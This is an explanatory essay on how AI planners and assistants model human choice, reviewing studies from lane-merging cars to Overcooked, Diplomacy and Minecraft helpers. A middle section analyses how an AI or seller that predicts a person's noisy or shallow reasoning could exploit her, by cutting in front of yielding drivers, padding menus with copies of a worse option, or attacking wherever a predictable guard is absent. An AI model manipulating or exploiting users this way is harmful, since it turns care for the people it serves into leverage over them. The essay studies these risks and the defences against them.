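Before changing lanes, a self-driving car has to predict whether the driver behind will let it in. In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) model that driver with quantal level-k, using levels up to 2 and a level-0 driver who treats other cars as fixed obstacles. They chose this over treating her as the follower in a Stackelberg game, which they argue makes her fully accommodating and requires her to predict the car's behaviour accurately.

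The planner keeps a probability for each combination of level and λ that a nearby driver might have. It simulates what could happen over the next four steps, drawing her reactions from those probabilities, and picks the action with the best average result. It then updates the probabilities based on whether she speeds up, slows down or does neither. The planner also gives a bonus to actions that should reveal more about her, such as moving the car half a metre towards her lane to test her reaction.

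When simulated drivers followed the model exactly, the planner identified the right level in 85 percent of runs with the bonus and 80.5 percent without it. Guessing between the two levels would be right 50 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues then tested lane changes among simulated cars that did not follow the model and gave way in half of the runs. They compared their planner with one that uses a neural network to predict other cars' paths.

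| Planner | Time to merge, 1 other car | Collisions | Time to merge, 6 other cars | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and λ, with bonus | 5.5 s | 2% | 10.2 s | 8% |
| Level and λ, no bonus | 7.0 s | 6% | 12.6 s | 12% |
| Neural network | 20.1 s | 0% | 31.5 s | 4% |

The new planner merged about three times as fast as the neural network but had more collisions, with four in 50 runs (8 percent) compared with two in 50 (4 percent). These are too few collisions to measure the difference well. No human drivers took part. A real driver might react to a car edging towards her in ways that neither the model nor the simulated traffic includes.

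The planner also assumes that the other driver's goals are known. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) instead infers two players' goals, reasoning levels and attitudes to risk together from their movements around each other in a simulated room. The method recovered the goals more accurately than one that ignored attitudes to risk, but the simulated players behaved exactly as the model assumed.

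### The same model can help or exploit

Dai and colleagues gave their planner a goal that counts its own delay and any collision, but not the other driver's delay. The better the planner recognises drivers who give way, the more often it can cut in front of them. A planner that also counted their delay could use the same model to merge without holding them up.

Suppose someone is choosing between two phone plans, worth 5 and 3 to her, and her λ is 1. She picks the worse plan 12 percent of the time. An assistant that can predict this can help by leaving out the worse plan. A seller who earns more from the worse plan can list five nearly identical versions of it, and the logit rule predicts that she'll pick one of them 40 percent of the time. Most people would notice the repetition, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a seller with a more accurate model could look for a trick that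 people don't notice.

An AI might also try to change how carefully someone chooses. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (Roth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot in which a robot encouraged one player of the gates game and discouraged another. The discouraged player had the higher λ, but with only two players, some other difference between them could easily explain this.

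People who reason less deeply than the AI are vulnerable even if they never make random errors. Suppose the roles in the two-target game are reversed, so that a person places the guard and an AI attacks, over many rounds. She assumes that the AI will attack A as often as it has so far, and she guards the target where she expects to lose more, so she guards A whenever more than a third of past attacks were on A.

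An AI that knows her rule can always attack the unguarded target. The share of attacks on A settles at one third, so the AI gains 10 a third of the time and 5 the rest, or 6.67 on average. Guarding A at random two-thirds of the time would halve her average loss to 3.33, and even tossing a coin would limit it to 5. Her belief about how often the AI attacks A is correct, and she best-responds to it, but she wrongly assumes that its choice doesn't depend on hers. The penny-matching program exploited predictable choices in a similar way.

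Guarding A at random two-thirds of the time protects her however well the AI can predict her. She doesn't need to understand how the AI reasons to use this strategy or to find out that she needs it. By her own model, she should have at least a one-in-three chance of catching the attacker in each round, so the chance of ten rounds without a catch should be less than 2 percent. If that happens, she has good reason to think her model is wrong and to switch to the random strategy.

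This defence works because the game has a safe strategy and she can calculate it. When an AI gives advice, the safe strategy may be to ignore it, but then she also loses any help the AI could have provided.

### Can competition protect the user?

Collina and colleagues model how a user can keep the benefit of AI help when every provider knows exactly how she chooses, including her λ, and would like to steer her. They show that competition can still protect her if the providers' biases cancel out, meaning that some weighted average of their payoffs is close to her own. For example, if medical AIs each favour a different manufacturer's drugs, one manufacturer's sale is another's lost sale, so the sales cancel out in the average, which then rewards only good treatment.

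In the proof, one provider hypothetically switches to the conversation rule that would help the user most. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this switch. If the result would be the same whichever provider switched, the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average is close to the user's own payoff, so she must already be doing nearly as well as she would with a fully helpful AI.

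The weak step is the claim that it doesn't matter who switches. Two helpful providers may leave her with slightly different estimates, and if two treatments are almost equally good, that difference can change a best responder's choice. It would barely change a quantal user's choice probabilities. The proof works because her choices are noisy, and Collina and colleagues suggest that a rational user might even commit to choosing this way.

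Too much noise also lowers the user's payoff, however, so the guarantee depends on λ in two opposite ways. Suppose her payoffs range from 0 to 1, she has n actions, and her estimates are off by at most e. With noisy choice, her payoff falls at most ln(n)/λ below what she could get with all the relevant information, and this limit shrinks as λ rises. The allowance for differences between providers, exp(4λe) − 1, grows with λ. With two actions, e = 0.001 and biases that cancel exactly, the guaranteed payoff falls short of the ideal by about 0.70 at λ = 1, 0.11 at λ = 13 and 0.50 at λ = 100. Precise users may still do well at λ = 100, but this proof gives only a weak guarantee for them. A separate result covers best responders, if a fully helpful AI could lead them to the best action.

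The proof also requires an impossibly long conversation, about 6 × 10²⁶ rounds, to guarantee estimates that accurate with 99 percent probability. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. It also assumes that the user's knowledge overlaps with the AIs', rather than the two being useful only in combination.

Collina and colleagues tested whether biases cancel by having a language model rate ethical scenarios and films under 100 different prompts. The best weighted combination of the ratings had 52 percent less error than the best single prompt for the scenarios and about 75 percent less for the films, where error was measured against real people's average rating. A simple average did poorly. They also simulated competition between providers, but with a user who best-responds and picks a single AI, so the guarantee for quantal users remains untested.

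Cancelling also can't remove a bias that all the providers share. If each of them profits when the user spends more time talking to an AI, every weighted average of their payoffs includes that aim. Collina and colleagues also assume that the user, although she chooses noisily, draws correct conclusions from what the AIs tell her, so their guarantee doesn't cover a user who takes each answer at face value.

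## Do human models learned from data do better?

Quantal response and level-k models start from a theory of how people choose, then fit one or two parameters to data. A developer with recordings of people could skip the theory and train a model to predict their next action. In small matrix games, neural networks trained this way predict slightly better than the best theories. Working alongside a person is harder, because much of what happens will be missing from the model's training data.

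### Copying recorded play

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Developers record many situations and the action a person took in each. They then train a neural network to give those actions a high probability. This method requires no information about payoffs or beliefs.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested a learned human model in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a kitchen, fill pots with onions and deliver the soup, and both score 20 points per delivery. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players in half of the recordings. They trained an AI cook to score as highly as possible alongside this model. For comparison, they trained one AI cook with copies of itself and another with a population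 of similar AIs.

Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three AI cooks. The cook trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The other cooks were rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they usually played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

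These results count against treating a person as a copy of the AI. That assumption is fairly safe in a zero-sum game, where an opponent's mistake can only help, but with a shared payoff a mistake hurts both players. The results provide little evidence about quantal response or level-k, because none of the AI cooks used either to model its partner. In simulations, the clone also misled a planning program, which got stuck in loops when its partner was a second clone, made from the other half of the recordings.

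### Partners trained without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an AI cook without recordings of human play. They first trained 32 AIs, each with copies of itself, and saved each at the start, middle and end of training. The cook then practised with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored significantly higher than a cook trained with a clone of human players, and people preferred playing with it.

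When the cook practised without the early versions, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of real players and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. An untrained AI acts much like a person with a precision (λ) of zero, so practising with all 96 versions is a little like preparing for a wide range of λ. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, though, because the clone learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen.

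Practising with partners of varied skill doesn't prepare an AI for people with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make only tomato soup. An AI cook trained with Strouse and colleagues' method keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless.

More recent work also varies the training kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people played with six AI cooks in two kitchens. The paper's own cook scored highest in both, although it had trained in neither and four of the others had trained in those kitchens. In 100 further kitchens, with AI partners, the cooks that had trained in a single kitchen failed. None of the six methods used recordings of people, so the study can't show whether a clone trained on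 equally varied kitchens would have done better.

### Imitation plus payoffs

A clone, a model trained to imitate people's moves, often plays worse than the people it copies. One chess clone learned from about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999 but played hundreds of rating points below them. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) corrected for this using piKL, a method that chooses moves based on payoffs as well as the clone's predictions.

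Let hⱼ be the probability that the clone gives action j, and πⱼ the action's expected payoff. piKL chooses probabilities pⱼ to maximise

Σ pⱼπⱼ − (1/λ) Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/hⱼ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used here as a penalty for moving away from the clone's choices. The solution is

pⱼ = hⱼ exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ hₖ exp(λπₖ).

This is the logit rule with an extra factor, h. If the clone makes every action equally likely, h cancels and leaves the ordinary logit rule. piKL is therefore quantal response with a human default in place of a uniform one. Jacob and colleagues point out that if all players have uniform defaults, their algorithm converges towards a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). At λ = 0, piKL copies the clone, and as λ rises, it approaches a best response. (They use λ for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/λ in the notation used here.)

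Suppose a commuter has taken route A nine times in ten, and route B is now better by 50 cents. With λ = 0.05 for each cent, the ordinary logit rule predicts that she takes B 92 percent of the time, while piKL predicts 58 percent. In piKL, her habit offsets 44 cents of B's advantage. An AI that saw her take B 58 percent of the time and assumed the ordinary logit rule would conclude that B was only 6 cents better.

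Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in a no-message version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. With λ at 10, piKL predicted people's moves about as accurately as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With λ at 1,000, piKL was less human-like, but it still predicted people's moves about 6 percent better than a similar search with no human default, and scored about 5 percent more.

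In chess and Go, they used a closely related penalty. For chess players rated about 1900, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. For players rated about 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because weaker players plan less. These gains are small, but they show that modelling what players were trying to achieve improved predictions even over clones trained on millions of games.

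A default policy cloned from human play also preserves people's conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to the cooperative card game Hanabi. It keeps the original clone as the default through repeated rounds of training so that the AI doesn't develop signals that people wouldn't understand.

### Which human model makes the best assistant?

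Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight human models in an assistance game built on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to infer from her actions what to build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

Two of the models learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data. One of these, trained with a method called PPO and a bonus for randomness, approximates a Boltzmann-rational human. Three others were clones made from 18 building sessions by five people, and three more used piKL with those clones as defaults. This table shows the two models trained without human data, and the clone and piKL model based on all 18 sessions. The second column shows the typical probability each model assigned to the action a person took when building alone. These probabilities are converted from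 Laidlaw and colleagues' prediction scores, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Human model | Probability of the person's action | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann) | 1 in 200,000 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| *People* | | *42%* | *95%* |

The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors added up. piKL predicted almost as well and built at about the same speed as people. It did so with data from only five people, probably because the payoffs supplied much of the information missing from the recordings.

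The approximately Boltzmann model did very badly, but this is not a fair test of quantal response in general. The model built far faster than people, so its λ was probably much too high. A lower λ would have slowed it down, but the model still wouldn't have captured habits such as people's preferred order for laying blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the other seven as simulated people. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, even though the clones predicted people slightly better. Part of piKL's advantage may come from the test, since three of the eight simulated people used piKL.

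Real people tried only one of these assistants, the one trained with the piKL model in the table. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human helper got 4.0. The study shows that training with a piKL model can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't show that real people would have found the other seven less useful.

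### Language models as simulated people

Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a researcher can describe a game to one and ask it to answer as a person would. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for GPT-4o, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They had it play the 11–20 game under each instruction and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched the choices of the 108 students in one of Arad and Rubinstein's original experiments.

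They then used this mixture to predict play in 1,500 new games, drawn from 883,320 variations with different number ranges, bonuses and rules. 4,249 people played these games, about three per game. The table shows how much more probability the mixture gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

| Alternative | Advantage of the mixture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
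| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Random guessing | 1.22 times |

The last row implies that random guessing predicted play better than both the cognitive hierarchy (CH) model and Nash equilibrium. The CH model was a weak baseline. Manning and Horton used the standard τ of 1.5, though they could have fitted τ to the same 108 students. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for larger games, 0.22, would have put 80 percent of people at level 0 and made the predictions close to random guessing. Manning and Horton also left out models that combine levels with noisy choice.

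The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A mixture of instructions to always pick a particular number matched the original game perfectly but failed in other versions. Instructions to act as historical figures didn't even fit the original game well. The successful mixture relied on level-k theory, and a language model worked out what each level would do under unfamiliar rules.

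In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used data to choose the instructions for a language model that simulates people. One language model read records of people's play and rated each person on traits such as sensitivity to payoffs. Another used those ratings to simulate the people. The researchers kept the trait that most improved predictions and tested it on new people under new rules. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 100 means as close to people's actual behavior as a second group of people would be.

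| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | Best single trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 |
| Variations on the 11–20 game | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 |

In the 11–20 games, the best trait was sensitivity to payoffs, which is close to a verbal description of λ. How carefully people think about their opponent's reasoning was the least useful of the seven traits during selection.

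These scores compare overall patterns of choice across groups of games. When Na and colleagues scored predictions for each version of the 11–20 game separately, the simulation without a profile did better than those with profiles. The profiles had produced roughly the right mix of choices but matched them to the wrong games. The separate scores matter more for an AI working with a person, because it needs to predict what that person will do in a particular situation.

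### Situations nobody has recorded

The profiles also transferred unpredictably between kinds of game. A profile learned from public goods or bargaining improved predictions in the 11–20 games, but one learned from the 11–20 games lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Without data from the new kind of game, a developer couldn't have known whether a profile would help or hurt.

Andrews and colleagues measured this risk for choices between lotteries. They fitted models to some groups of people, tested them on others, and divided each error by the lowest achievable error. At their best, both prospect theory and a machine-learning method came within 2 percent of that minimum. But in the worst 5 percent of cases, prospect theory's error was at least 2.6 times the minimum and the machine-learning method's was at least 6.4 times. The difference between the methods almost disappeared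 when all the groups had faced the same lotteries, so most of the added error came from new lotteries rather than new people. Liang cautions that more evidence is needed to show how widely this pattern holds. None of the cooking or building studies made the equivalent comparison between a clone and a well-fitted quantal model on the same unfamiliar task.

An AI that plans around a clone can also create situations the clone hasn't seen. Carroll and colleagues trained their clone on recordings of people playing with other people, and it couldn't adapt to its partner as real players did. They warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a clone's errors in situations outside its recordings. A trained AI may therefore settle on behaviour that works only because the clone responds in ways no person would.

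Structured models also have exploitable errors, but a developer can look for them by recomputing a plan with λ at half or twice its estimated value. A neural network has too many parameters for such a simple check. The automated program search that Wang and colleagues used for rock-paper-scissors partly avoids this problem, because a person can read the programs it finds.

Theory can also supply training data where recordings of people are scarce. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models trained on data from simulated people who revise their beliefs by known rules could also follow those rules with parameter values outside the training range. The test measured how closely the language models matched the rules' predictions, so it shows that they learned the theories but doesn't show whether the theories describe people.

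With piKL, a developer can also rely less on the clone in unfamiliar situations by raising λ or making the default more uniform. Both changes put more weight on payoffs, so the developer needs to know them. The Minecraft game has an exact score for each block in every possible house, but nobody has written down such scores for most of the work people would want an assistant to do.
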